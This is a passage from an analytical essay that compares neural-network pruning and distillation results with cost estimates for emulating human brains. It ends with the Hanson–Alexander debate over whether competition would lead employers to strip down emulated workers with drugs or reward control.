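Brains also reorganise after injury. *Large-scale resculpting of cortical circuits in children after surgical resection* examined nine children who had lost from a small piece of cortex to a whole hemisphere, and found that their visual perception was largely normal. A frozen emulation could not reorganise, so after a deletion it would remain like a patient in the first hours after a stroke. Even with working plasticity, an emulated adult would probably recover less than a child does.

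Some differences put the patients at a disadvantage. Strokes destroy whatever the blocked artery supplied, tumours press on healthy tissue, and seizures disturb otherwise intact parts of the brain. A lesion may also cut fibres that only pass through the damaged area. An engineer could delete chosen neurons and leave those fibres in place, or send the surviving neurons imitations of the signals they used to receive. Elliot's surgeons could do neither, so his difficulties may be worse than those that carefully deleting the same region would cause.

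## Artificial neural networks pruned or distilled for one job

Unlike Elliot's surgeons, engineers who prune artificial neural networks can choose exactly which connections to delete and can retrain what remains. They prune routinely, mostly because smaller networks are cheaper to run. Their results are the best evidence of how much a trained system can lose and still do one job, although many of those results depend on the retraining.

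### Choosing which connections to delete

A network's loss $L$ measures how wrong its outputs are. An engineer could find out how much a weight, or connection strength, matters by setting it to zero and measuring the loss again, but a large language model has billions of weights. In 1990 LeCun and colleagues proposed a shortcut called Optimal Brain Damage, and *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020) sets out its steps. If each weight $w_i$ changes by a small amount $\delta_i$, the loss changes by roughly

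$$\Delta L \approx \sum_i g_i \delta_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \sum_j H_{ij}\, \delta_i \delta_j$$

where $g_i$ is the slope of the loss as $w_i$ changes and $H_{ij}$ is its second derivative with respect to $w_i$ and $w_j$. The method then makes two simplifying assumptions. Training has already brought the loss to a minimum, so every slope is zero. The weights also do not interact, so only the terms with $i = j$ remain. Deleting weight $k$ means setting $\delta_k = -w_k$, which gives the score

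$$s_k = \frac{1}{2} H_{kk} w_k^2$$

Engineers delete the weights with the lowest scores, retrain the network and repeat.

Suppose a network has two weights, $w_1 = 2$ with $H_{11} = 0.1$, and $w_2 = 0.5$ with $H_{22} = 4$. The scores are

$$s_1 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.1 \times 2^2 = 0.2, \qquad s_2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 \times 0.5^2 = 0.5$$

The engineer should therefore delete $w_1$, even though it is four times as large, because the loss is much less sensitive to it.

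If the weights do interact, with $H_{12} = 0.5$, the damage from deleting both is $0.2 + 0.5 + H_{12} w_1 w_2 = 1.2$, whereas adding their separate scores gives 0.7. The extra 0.5 comes from the same kind of interaction that Mahdavi and colleagues measured between neurons in the fly's walking circuit. *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a later method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, which accounts for these interactions and also adjusts the surviving weights. In the example, it would delete $w_1$ and raise $w_2$ from 0.5 to 0.75, which reduces the damage from 0.2 to 0.075. But the method needs a table with a row and a column for every weight, so a network with a billion weights would need 10^18 entries.

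### Removing whole units

Setting scattered weights to zero doesn't shrink the network's tables of numbers, so the network runs little faster on ordinary chips. Structured pruning makes the tables smaller by removing whole neurons, groups of neurons or layers. *S³* (2026) extends Optimal Brain Damage to such blocks by adding up the scores of the weights in each block. Other methods measure how active a unit is, or how much the output changes without it. Deleting neurons from an emulation would also be structured pruning.

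In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained small image-recognition networks, deleted the smallest weights, reset the others to their values from before training, and trained the networks again. The pruned network, often less than a fifth of the original size, could learn the task as well as the full one had. It usually did worse if the researchers gave it new random starting values. They called such a network a winning lottery ticket. An engineer could not repeat this with an emulated adult, because nobody has a record of the person's synapses at birth.

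### Training a small network to imitate a large one

In distillation, the small network, called the student, usually learns from the probabilities behind the large network's answers. A language model gives each possible next word a number $z_i$, and a formula turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The constant $T$, called the temperature, makes the probabilities more even when it is high. If three candidate words have the numbers 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at $T = 1$, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at $T = 2$. The student produces its own probabilities $q_i$ at the same temperature, and training reduces the difference between the two sets:

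$$L_{\text{distil}} = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

This loss is zero only when the student matches the large network's probabilities exactly. The student learns more from the probabilities than from the chosen word alone, because they show which other words would have been nearly as good. An emulated translator would say only one word at a time, so to estimate the probabilities, an engineer could restart a saved copy many times with slightly different noise and count the answers.

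### Language models cut down for a domain

In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) pruned four language models already specialised for mathematics or programming. They compared each neuron's activity on the target task with its activity on general questions and everyday conversation, then removed 5 to 35 per cent of the neurons, starting with those least specific to the task. They did not prune the attention mechanism.

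The larger mathematics model, which has 7 billion weights, solved 94.5 per cent of a set of school problems before pruning. It solved 89.2 per cent after losing 15 per cent of its neurons, and 57.9 per cent after losing 35 per cent. Retraining on about 7,500 similar problems raised the last figure to 73.8 per cent. Pruning harmed a programming model with 1.5 billion weights much more. Losing only 5 per cent of its neurons reduced its score from 62.8 to 47.6, and retraining recovered little more than one point.

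After losing 35 per cent of its neurons, the larger mathematics model failed to stop properly in over 99 per cent of its answers and went on repeating symbols or phrases. The accuracy scores did not reflect this fault because in many cases the model had already given the right answer, which the researchers counted as correct. Retraining reduced the rate of these failures to 18 per cent.

When Siam and colleagues instead removed the 10% of neurons most specific to the task, accuracy on that task fell to zero, while performance on the other tasks held up better. These models therefore have neurons that matter mainly for one kind of work. But the researchers' score is a poor guide to which neurons are safe to delete, because a neuron that is useful for mathematics but even more active in conversation gets a low score for mathematics, so pruning removes it.

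Some larger models are easier to cut because they already consist of separate parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in most of its layers and uses eight for each token. In *PreMoE*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ranked the experts by how highly the router scored them on a few hundred examples from one domain. They then deleted the lower-ranked half in each layer, without retraining the model. The table gives percentage scores on four tests.

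| Version of DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Broad knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 96.6 | 69.1 | 73.2 | 82.3 |
| Half kept for mathematics | 97.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 62.8 |
| Half kept for programming | 87.8 | 66.4 | 40.9 | 56.7 |
| Half kept for a mixture of domains | 96.4 | 65.1 | 70.7 | 71.4 |

The two specialists kept nearly all their performance in their own domains but lost a lot elsewhere. The version of the same size pruned for a mixture scored only slightly lower than each specialist on that specialist's own test, so specialising gained very little at this size. It might gain more after deeper cuts, since with three quarters of the experts removed, the mathematics score was still 93.4 but the programming score had fallen to 49.6.

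How much a specialist loses outside its domain also depends on how engineers choose the experts. The science specialist in this study scored 8.5 on programming. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, also kept half of DeepSeek-R1's experts for science, but ranked them differently, using only 25 examples. Their specialist scored 53.6 on a similar programming test, compared with 63.3 for the complete model. But their mathematics specialist scored 3.5 on a test of operating a computer, compared with 40.5 for the complete model.

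Choosing which experts to keep by how often the model uses them works badly. When Pei and colleagues kept the most frequently used half, the programming score fell to 5.9. Some experts were rarely among the router's candidates but ranked first more than half the time when they were. Deleting an emulation's least active neurons first would similarly risk removing some that are rarely active but important.

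Deleting even a very small part of a network can severely damage it. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing three particular experts of the roughly 6,000 in Qwen3-30B-A3B raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 8.70 to 59.86. Removing three others raised it only to 8.71.

Brains do not have a router that switches between interchangeable experts, so ordinary "dense" models, which use all their weights on every token, may be a closer comparison. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*, pruned one such model, Llama3-8B, without retraining. They deleted a neuron only if it had little effect in the chosen language, in the chosen subject area and on the chosen task. Removing a quarter of the model's weights lowered its average score on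 the target tasks from 59.7 to 53.3 and its score on a general knowledge test from 63.1 to 51.9. Removing 45 per cent lowered the scores to 50.6 and 48.4.

The decline is fairly gentle for such a large cut, but the specialist was worse at its own job from the start. Zhao and colleagues also leave open whether their pruned models can still learn well from further training.

### Pruning a general model or training a small one

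Another way to get a small model for one job is to train it from scratch on that job alone. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, show that this sometimes fails because a narrow skill depends on simpler ones. They trained networks to tell whether a string of ones and zeros had an odd or even number of ones in 16 particular positions. In 40 attempts, no network learned this within two billion examples. When the training also included four easier versions with four positions each, 27 out of 40 learned the full task.

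The researchers admit that the task is contrived. Many useful skills do not need such broad training, and they point out that developers of self-driving cars do not train their systems on general text. But the result suggests one reason a specialised system cut from a general one might beat a system trained only for that job.

They also compared the methods on a practical task, predicting the next piece of text in Python files. They pruned a language model with a billion weights to several sizes, retrained it on Python, and compared it with small networks trained from scratch and with students distilled from a model with 8 billion weights. For a given size and quality, the pruned model needed less new data than either. The comparison doesn't count the training of the original general model, which is reasonable if somebody already has one. The researchers describe the finding as tentative,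 partly because they did not tune the training settings much. They also did not test the Python models on anything else, so nobody knows how narrow those models were.

After moderate retraining, models that had lost random parts did about as well as those that had lost the parts with the least estimated effect on Python. But Siam and colleagues found that before any retraining, choosing neurons by their activity consistently beat choosing at random. Retraining probably makes up for a poor choice. If so, choosing well matters most for a system that nobody can retrain.

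Michaud and colleagues also ask whether a model's generality comes from a large collection of separate skills or from one algorithm that every task uses. If the skills are separate, engineers should be able to keep the few they need, but if every task uses one algorithm, a narrow system may never be as good as a general one even at its own job. The sharp losses outside a specialist's domain fit the first possibility better. But the specialists cut from DeepSeek-R1 shared most of their experts, so much of what they used may still have been general.

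### Repairing a pruned emulation

More bookkeeping practice would not repair a pruned emulation of a bookkeeper if the emulation were frozen, and it might do harm if the plasticity rules were slightly wrong. Practice is nonetheless the repair an engineer would probably want to use.

Engineers could instead adjust the synapses from outside, as Lappalainen and colleagues did when they fitted their model of the fly's visual system. They would need to calculate how each synapse affects the bookkeeping errors, which is difficult in a network of spiking neurons because a tiny change in input can decide whether a neuron spikes. The fly researchers also had far fewer numbers to adjust than a human brain has synapses. Each adjustment would also make the model less like the original brain and more like an ordinary network trained from an unusually complicated starting point, though it might still do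 the bookkeeping well.

The scoring method would also need to change. Optimal Brain Damage assumes that training has already minimised the loss an engineer cares about. Nobody trained a bookkeeper's brain to minimise bookkeeping errors alone, so the slopes $g_i$ would generally not be zero. An engineer would have to include them in the score, and might find deletions that reduced the errors.

The methods that use no retraining are therefore the most relevant to a frozen emulation. They suggest that a large cut doesn't have to destroy a skill, but the best of these methods rely on a model that already divides its work among experts and leaves most experts idle. The dense models lost some of their target skill when engineers pruned them without retraining.

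### Distilling seconds and distilling years

Distillation avoids the repair problem because the student can be an ordinary artificial network that engineers know how to train. The emulation only has to supply examples, much as living animals would in lo-fi uploading.

An emulation could quickly supply training examples of behaviour that lasts a few seconds. An emulated translator dictating 150 words a minute without a break would take over 12 years to produce a billion words, but a thousand copies could do it in less than five days. Engineers might also need far fewer words if they started from an existing language model. If they could match parts of the student network to regions of the brain, they could train it on the activity of billions of neurons as well, which would provide far more information per second than speech does.

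Distilling how the translator changes over years would be much harder. A thousand copies that each work for a day provide a thousand days of translation, but no example of how ten years of work changes somebody's judgement. An emulation would probably have to live through the ten years to provide one. Running it faster would shorten the engineers' wait, but the emulation would still experience ten years, which raises ethical questions. The student would also have only one example from that life, and it might need many to learn how different experiences change a person. It would also learn any slight errors in the emulation's plasticity rules.

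Some jobs may not need any of this. A translation company could start with a student distilled from short pieces of work and retrain it whenever clients corrected its mistakes. The student would not develop as the original translator would have, but the company might not care. A job like Elliot's is harder to distil from short examples, because he had trouble organising a whole afternoon, and a few seconds of his work might have looked normal.

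## What an emulated brain would cost to run, whole or cut down

Published estimates suggest that an emulated brain would be extremely expensive to run, mainly because a computer would have to hold trillions of synapses in memory. That expense would be a translation company's main reason to prune or distil the emulation.

### Counting the operations

Estimates of computing power usually count floating-point operations, each an addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second, depending on the level of detail. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists three of their estimates: 10^18 for a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 for a model of the cells' electrical behaviour, and 10^25 for one that also includes their metabolism. From the trend in supercomputers, Sandberg and Bostrom expected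 a $1 million machine to reach 10^18 as early as 2019. Their forecast was much too optimistic. The supercomputer El Capitan reached 1.7 × 10^18 in 2024, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical price of such machines at $600 million.

Zanichelli and colleagues analyse two models of their own. The simpler uses integrate-and-fire neurons. The more detailed divides each neuron into five compartments, tracks the membrane channels in each, and lets recent activity briefly strengthen or weaken a synapse. Both leave out neuromodulators and long-term plasticity, so either would in effect be a frozen emulation.

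*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* takes the running costs of the detailed model from the data they published. The model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. A synapse takes 8 operations per step, or 80,000 a second, and a neuron takes 3.45 million a second. With 170 trillion synapses and 86 billion neurons, the total is

$$(1.7 \times 10^{14})(8 \times 10^{4}) + (8.6 \times 10^{10})(3.45 \times 10^{6}) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{19}$$

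operations a second. Synapses account for 98 per cent of it.

Nvidia's H100, a processor widely used for AI, performs about 6.7 × 10^13 ordinary operations a second, so the model would need about 209,000 of them. Its advertised speed is much higher but applies to dense matrix multiplication, which AI models use and brain models mostly do not. Zanichelli and colleagues used the advertised speed when they judged that xAI's Colossus cluster, then 100,000 H100s, could run a human-scale model. At the H100's speed for ordinary operations, the cluster would perform about half the operations needed each second.

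### Why memory matters more than arithmetic

Cortical neurons fire only a few times a second, so a program that updated every synapse at every step would do a lot of unnecessary work. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, using about 100 operations to calculate how the synapse has changed since the previous spike. If neurons fire once a second on average, this reduces the operations needed for all the synapses from 1.4 × 10^19 a second to 1.7 × 10^16. The neurons, at 3 × 10^17 operations a second, then account for nearly all the arithmetic.

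Memory does not shrink in the same way, because the computer has to store every synapse, even idle ones. The post allows 32 bytes per synapse, half of them for the long-term plasticity that Zanichelli and colleagues left out. That comes to about 5 petabytes, or 5 million gigabytes. Storing some of the numbers less precisely reduces it to about 3.5 petabytes, or 21 bytes per synapse. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so an emulation would need about 44,000 H100s to have enough memory, although about 5,000 could do the arithmetic.

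The post's central estimate is nonetheless 20,000 processors, because it assumes that engineers could delete many of the weakest synapses without harm. The figure for a "whole" emulation therefore already includes some pruning. Nobody has tested this assumption on a detailed brain model. Freezing the emulation would also save roughly half the memory.

Schons also arrives at about 20,000 processors, but for a model with the simplest kind of neuron, so the agreement is partly a coincidence. The closest practical test was at Fudan University, where researchers simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,012 processors in work published in 2024. They included only 47.8 trillion synapses and inferred the wiring from brain scans far too coarse to show single cells. Even so, the model ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, which Schons attributes mainly to processors waiting for messages from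 one another. Running a more detailed model in real time on 20,000 processors would take much better software as well as better hardware.

### The break-even size

The post, written with Claude's help, assumes an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, so an emulation that needs 20,000 of them would cost $40,000 an hour. It compares this with a senior professional who costs $200 an hour.

If the emulation worked at human speed and did equally good work, an employer could afford only 100 processors for the same $200. The emulation would have to shrink to 0.5 per cent of its original size. More generally, let $w$ be the professional's hourly cost, $s$ the emulation's speed relative to a person, $p$ the hourly price of a processor and $G$ the number of processors for the whole emulation. The largest share $f$ that an employer could afford to keep is

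$$f = \frac{s\,w}{p\,G}$$

At five times human speed, each hour of computing produces five hours of work, so the employer could afford 500 processors, or 2.5 per cent of the 20,000 assumed for the whole emulation. The post gives a range of 10,000 to 40,000 processors for the whole emulation, so the break-even share at human speed is between 0.25 and 1 per cent.

The post considers about five times human speed the most that is feasible. Each of the 20,000 processors would simulate 4.3 million neurons and take 11 microseconds to advance them by one step. Running at five times human speed would allow 20 microseconds per step, which leaves some time for communication, but running at ten times would allow only 10, which is too short for the computation alone.

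The post's figures for memory traffic suggest that the speed limit is lower. Even with the weakest synapses removed, an emulation running at five times human speed would have to move about 31 petabytes a second in and out of memory. Because the synapses it needs are scattered, 20,000 processors could probably move only 6 to 18 petabytes a second. The limit may therefore be between one and three times human speed, and the 2.5 per cent target is probably too generous.

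A hundred processors hold 8 terabytes, enough for about 390 billion synapses at 21 bytes each. A neuron in the human cortex has about 10,000 synapses on average, so the processors could hold some 38 million neurons with their usual connections, just over half the roughly 70 million in a mouse's whole brain. More human neurons would fit if each kept only its strongest synapses, but that pruning would also have to preserve the professional's skill.

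### What deleting whole regions would save

Cutting the cerebellum from an emulation would remove most of the brain's neurons but probably only a small share of its synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues give the cerebellum 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, the cerebral cortex 16 billion, and everywhere else less than 1 billion. They also report an estimate of 164 trillion synapses for the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. A Japanese simulation of the cerebellum used 68 billion neurons but only 5.4 trillion synapses, or about 80 per neuron. Most of the cerebellum's neurons are tiny granule cells that receive only a handful of inputs each.

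Deleting the cerebellum would remove 80 per cent of the neurons but only about 3 per cent of the synapses. In an event-driven program, this would eliminate about three quarters of the arithmetic, but the emulation would still need nearly as many processors to hold the remaining synapses. The deletion would save about $1,300 of the $40,000 hourly running cost. It could also impair the emulation's thinking, as a missing cerebellum does in people.

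The 5.4 trillion figure was estimated with a model rather than counted, and may be too low. If the real number were five times as high, deleting the cerebellum would still save only about 14 per cent.

The saving from removing the senses and movement is harder to estimate. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a "surprisingly poor understanding" of how many synapses neurons have in different areas of the human brain. The table assumes that synapses are spread evenly across the neocortex and that the number of processors falls in proportion to the synapses deleted.

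| Parts deleted | Synapses left | Processors | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Cerebellum | 97% | 19,400 | $38,700 |
| Cerebellum and a quarter of the neocortex | 73% | 14,500 | $29,100 |
| Cerebellum and half of the neocortex | 49% | 9,700 | $19,400 |
| Enough to break even at five times human speed | 2.5% | 500 | $1,000 |
| Enough to break even at human speed | 0.5% | 100 | $200 |

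Even if an engineer could delete half the neocortex without harming the emulation's work, it would still cost nearly 100 times as much as the professional. The engineer would have to make most of the cuts in the regions that do the thinking. No evidence from artificial networks suggests that a demanding skill would survive such deep cuts. The specialised versions of DeepSeek-R1 had lost only half their experts, and the fly's walking circuit had lost about 97 per cent of its neurons but only had to keep a steady rhythm.

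### Carlsmith's much lower estimate

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, whether or not the program worked like a brain. He consulted more than 30 experts, considered four methods of estimation, and concluded that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough. That is about 14,000 times less than the detailed model needs.

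Much of this gap comes from how often the detailed model updates its synapses. Using one method, Carlsmith estimates that reproducing the brain's signalling and learning well enough to do its tasks would take 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Simulating the event-driven synapses takes 1.7 × 10^16, which is within that range. Most of the remaining computation goes into simulating five compartments in every neuron, so Carlsmith's estimate implies that much simpler neurons would be enough.

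Fifteen H100s can perform 10^15 operations a second for $30 an hour, far less than the professional's $200. But this estimate covers only operations, not the cost of memory, and assumes that somebody has the right program. An engineer could not get that program by deleting parts of an emulation, because the saving comes from replacing the emulation's equations with ones that do the same work with less computation. Finding those equations would take reverse engineering or distillation.

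### Scanning once and copying many times

Someone would have to pay to create an emulation before anyone could run or prune it. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse connectome would cost $200 million to $300 million for the images and another $7 billion to $21 billion for people to correct the tracing. The work could take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks it could be done in about five years for $100 million. Technicians can swell the tissue until its synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope, and colour-code the neurons with protein tags. Google's tracing software, PATHFINDER, also reduces the human correction needed by a factor of about 80.

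Schons multiplies the cost of a mouse connectome by 1,000 to estimate that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions each. The post on emulation and the AI transition gives a lower estimate of about $4 billion for a one-year scan, but it assumes 16,000 fast microscopes that can also resolve single synapses, which current microscopes of this speed cannot yet do. Neither estimate includes the cost of the experiments needed to find out how the cells behave.

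Schons guesses that a complete emulation would cost about $1 billion for a mouse in the 2030s and tens of billions for a human by the late 2040s, if researchers first succeed with a small animal such as a fly. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and the dates could slip by ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human. His human figure is lower than his estimate for the first human scan alone at today's prices, so he presumably expects scanning to become cheaper. The Allen Institute, where one of his co-authors works, said in May 2026 that fly and zebrafish emulations could arrive in three to eight years and a human one in a few decades. It expects a human emulation to occupy an entire data centre.

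These dates may not help an employer much. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would not preserve any one person's memories. Such an emulation might have a typical human brain's abilities without having learned French or bookkeeping.

The cost of a scan matters less if many copies share it. If an emulation costs $40 billion to create and 10,000 copies run without a break for five years, creating it adds about $91 to each hour of running. That is little next to $40,000 an hour, but it would raise the cost of a pruned emulation that runs for $200 an hour by almost half, and the emulation would have to be pruned further to compensate.

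### Competing with purpose-built AI

A pruned emulation that matched the cost of a human professional could still be far more expensive than purpose-built AI. The post estimates that an AI model would use about 3,000 output tokens to write a 2,000-word memo, which would cost 3 to 9 cents at $10 to $30 per million tokens. If an emulated professional took three hours to write the same memo, it would cost $120,000 on the full emulation and $600 on one pruned to break even with a human.

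This comparison slightly favours the AI model, because many models now generate a lot of hidden text before they answer. But even 100 times as many tokens would cost less than $10. The AI model's memo might also be worse and might need checking, though a pruned emulation's work would need checking too.

Comparing hardware gives a smaller gap. The post assumes one running copy of a leading AI model occupies 8 to 16 H100s, which cost $16 to $32 an hour. To match that cost, an emulation working at human speed would have to shrink to between 0.04 and 0.08 per cent of its size. The post also considers future AI models that need 100 processors or more, which would cost at least as much per hour as the emulation at its break-even size. However, each of these models could write much faster than a person and serve many customers at once.

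Cheaper memory would make emulations more competitive with people. El Capitan has about 540 times as much memory as the leading Japanese supercomputer of 2004. If machines of a similar price keep improving at that rate, a 200-fold gain will take about 17 years. A whole emulation could then cost as little as the professional in the early 2040s, before Schons expects one to exist. An employer might not need to prune it to save money. But cheaper memory would also make AI models cheaper to run, so emulations would not necessarily become more competitive with them.

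Storing each synapse in fewer bytes would help emulations in particular, but only up to a point. Just recording which of 86 billion neurons a synapse connects to takes about 37 bits, or nearly 5 bytes. At 5 bytes per synapse, all 170 trillion would still fill the memory of more than 10,000 H100s. Since most connections are local, compression might reduce this further.

Specialised chips are another possibility. Intel's Hala Point system, whose design imitates some features of neurons, can hold 128 billion synapses. About 1,300 of them could hold a whole brain's synapses, and three or four could hold an emulation at the break-even size, if the chips could run synapses as complicated as those in the detailed model.

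The estimates could also be too low. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that realistic neurons may need hundreds of compartments each instead of five. With 500 per neuron, the neurons alone would take about 3 × 10^19 operations a second, and the emulation would need some 230,000 processors even at a lower precision that doubles their speed. Deleting the cerebellum would then save most of the cost, because the cost would depend more on arithmetic than on memory, but running the rest of the brain would still be far too expensive for ordinary work.

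A pruned emulation could compete with AI only if the estimates of its size were wrong by a factor of thousands, or if AI could not do the job to an acceptable standard. Any such shortfall seems unlikely to last for most office work if AI keeps improving over the decades it may take to emulate a human brain. A customer might still pay for the judgement of a particular person whom no AI could replace, but would have good reason to refuse a copy of that person with 99.5 per cent of the synapses missing.

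## Whether competition would produce stripped-down emulated workers

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that whole emulations become cheap enough to hire before purpose-built AI can do the same work. Employers would then not need to prune an emulation just to afford it. They might still gain from changing it, and Hanson and Alexander disagree about how far competition would push them to do so.

### Choosing, copying and tweaking workers

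An employer who found one excellent programmer could train her emulation once and run a million copies. Hanson therefore expects employers to get most of what they want through selection. In his book, most wages go to about 1,000 "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. In a world of eight billion people, that is one person in eight million, and Hanson considers them about as exceptional as Olympic gold medallists. They already tend to be workaholics, perhaps working 12 hours a day.

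Because emulations are easy to copy, wages fall. By the time companies have scanned 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful tweaks, Hanson expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of running an emulation.

Copies called "spurs" do most of the work. Each begins with a workday and ends or retires by the close of it. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but the employer loses whatever they learned. Many of their tasks take about an hour.

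Tweaks matter less in this scenario. Hanson thinks brains are too complicated for emulations to lose any major human ability completely. They are more likely to lose some of their interest in art, sex or parenting, and particular brain regions might grow or shrink. Even a tweak that worked like castration might not remove the wish for a partner, since eunuchs often wanted to marry.

### Alexander's case for the single-minded worker

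In his *Book Review*, Alexander accepts most of this but thinks tweaks would go much further. Many would resemble psychiatric drugs. A drug for a living person acts on the whole brain and has to be safe for the rest of the body, but an engineer could apply the same effect to one small region of an emulation, which has no body to harm.

Research would also speed up, because scientists could run a randomised trial on thousands of copies of one person and reload any copy that died. Some tweaks would need no research. Alexander points out that a high dose of the antidepressant Paxil already suppresses sexual desire, so he expects employers to copy that effect almost immediately.

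He then considers stimulants. Their main drawbacks are addiction and damage to health, which hardly matter in a mind that an employer can restore from a backup. Employers would therefore have good reason to keep all their workers on an improved version of Adderall, and would raise the dose if an emulation that drafts contracts became distracted by philosophy.

The last step is control of the brain's reward centres. Emulations that controlled their own would no longer care about leisure. Alexander thinks they would be worse off than slaves if their bosses had control instead. He doubts that public disgust would prevent this, because employers could ignore the 99 per cent of people who refused and copy the 1 per cent who agreed.

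With both stimulants and reward control, workers might "never have nor want to have any thought about anything other than working". Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between this result and an "Ascended Economy" in which companies run by algorithms trade only with one another. He takes the latter idea from the writer Nick Land.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He thinks Alexander underestimates how useful human habits are. These habits arose because they helped our ancestors compete, so he expects a competitive economy to "repair, reform, and repurpose" them instead of discarding them.

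He gives several examples. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this does not seem to depend much on how motivated they are. Workers whose minds wander lose time on the immediate task but may notice a hidden problem or an opportunity. People who focus only on their tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and handle office politics, and love and sex can help form those relationships.

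Alexander himself is another example, since he works full time as a psychiatrist and also writes long, careful essays. Hanson doubts that drugs to make Alexander forget sex and daydream less would make him more productive overall, and says employers would want many copies of him much as he is. Hanson also objects to Alexander's low opinion of lives devoted to work, which is a moral question rather than a prediction. He claims only that thoughtless workers would not be the most productive ones in the early period his book describes, and offers no assurances about the long term.

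The argument from evolution is too weak to establish Hanson's conclusion, because natural selection favoured people who had surviving children, which is not what employers pay for. Hunger was essential to our ancestors but would be useless to an emulated bookkeeper. Still, Hanson is right that a trait's usefulness can be hard to see. Few employers would have guessed that Elliot, the frontal-lobe patient, might need his emotional reactions to keep a job.

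### What breaks and daydreams are worth

Some of the best-known evidence on long hours comes from British munitions factories in the First World War, where a government committee collected data on hours and output that the economist John Pencavel later analysed (World Economic Forum, 2016). According to AEI's *When Human Fatigue Becomes AI's Weakest Link* (2025), he found that output per hour fell steeply after about 50 hours a week and that hours beyond 55 to 60 reduced total output. Hanson's 12-hour day would come to 60 hours over a five-day week and 84 over seven.

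Factory work tires the muscles, which an emulation doesn't have, so call-centre work is a closer comparison. A study by Marion Collewet and Jan Sauermann, described by IZA, found that workers at a Dutch call centre handled fewer calls per hour on days when they worked longer, even though most were part-time. Mental fatigue therefore seems to reduce productivity well before anyone reaches 50 hours a week.

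The evidence that short breaks help is weaker than Hanson suggests in his reply. In *Frequent Short Rest Breaks from Computer Work*, Henning and colleagues (1997) asked computer operators at two workplaces to take three 30-second breaks and one three-minute break every hour. Productivity did not improve among the 73 operators at the larger site. It improved among the 19 at the smaller site only when the breaks included stretching, so the benefit may have been more physical than mental.

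*"Give me a break!"* (Albulescu and colleagues, 2022) combined 22 samples to review the effects of breaks of up to ten minutes. Breaks made people feel more energetic and less tired, each by about 0.35 standard deviations. The average effect on performance was 0.16 standard deviations and not statistically significant, though longer breaks helped more.

The usual evidence for the value of daydreaming is an experiment by Baird and colleagues (2012), *Inspired by Distraction*. They asked 145 people to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, gave most of them a 12-minute interval, and then set the same problems again. People who spent the interval on an easy task, which let their minds wander, improved by about 40 per cent. Those who rested or did a demanding task did not improve significantly. But Smeekens and Kane (2016) found no link between mind-wandering and creative answers in three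 further studies.

A tweak might also remove some kinds of tiredness directly. Inverse reports on a study in which scans of people's brains during a working day showed that hard mental work can cause glutamate to build up in a region involved in planning. If this build-up causes fatigue, an engineer could reset the emulation's glutamate level every few minutes. A simpler emulation might not model the build-up, and so might never tire this way.

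### What stimulants do to good workers

Ordinary stimulants have small effects on cognition in healthy people who have slept. In *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (2020), Roberts and colleagues reviewed placebo-controlled trials and found an average improvement of 0.21 standard deviations with methylphenidate (Ritalin) and 0.12 with modafinil. They found no clear overall benefit from amphetamine.

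Most such trials use simple tests of attention or memory. Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, asked forty volunteers to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit, a task closer to office work. Each volunteer took methylphenidate, amphetamine, modafinil and a placebo on different days. On the drugs, they spent more time and tried more moves than on the placebo, but chose less valuable sets. People who had been above average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs.

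This last result supports Hanson's guess about Alexander, since employers would be copying exceptional people whose methods already work well. But Franke and colleagues (2017) found more mixed results when 39 chess players played a total of 3,059 timed games against a computer. Methylphenidate and modafinil made the players think for longer, so they lost more games on time and did no better overall. When the researchers excluded those losses, players scored higher on both drugs than on the placebo.

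These trials tested single doses of drugs that act on the whole brain, so they are weak evidence about a tweak aimed at one region. A commenter on Overcoming Bias adds that an engineer could reset the chemical changes that cause tolerance. Alexander is also right that trials on copies would be powerful. Researchers normally need about 400 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations reliably. They could get 400 copies very quickly, and differences between people would no longer obscure the result.

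Reward control has a different weakness, which is that the employer must be able to recognise good work. Researchers have known since the 1950s that rats will repeatedly press a lever to stimulate certain parts of their own brains, so rewards of this kind can drive a simple action. But if an employer rewarded legal advice by the number of pages, the emulation would presumably come to enjoy writing long documents, whether or not the advice was good.

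### Rested copies and groups that accept deletion

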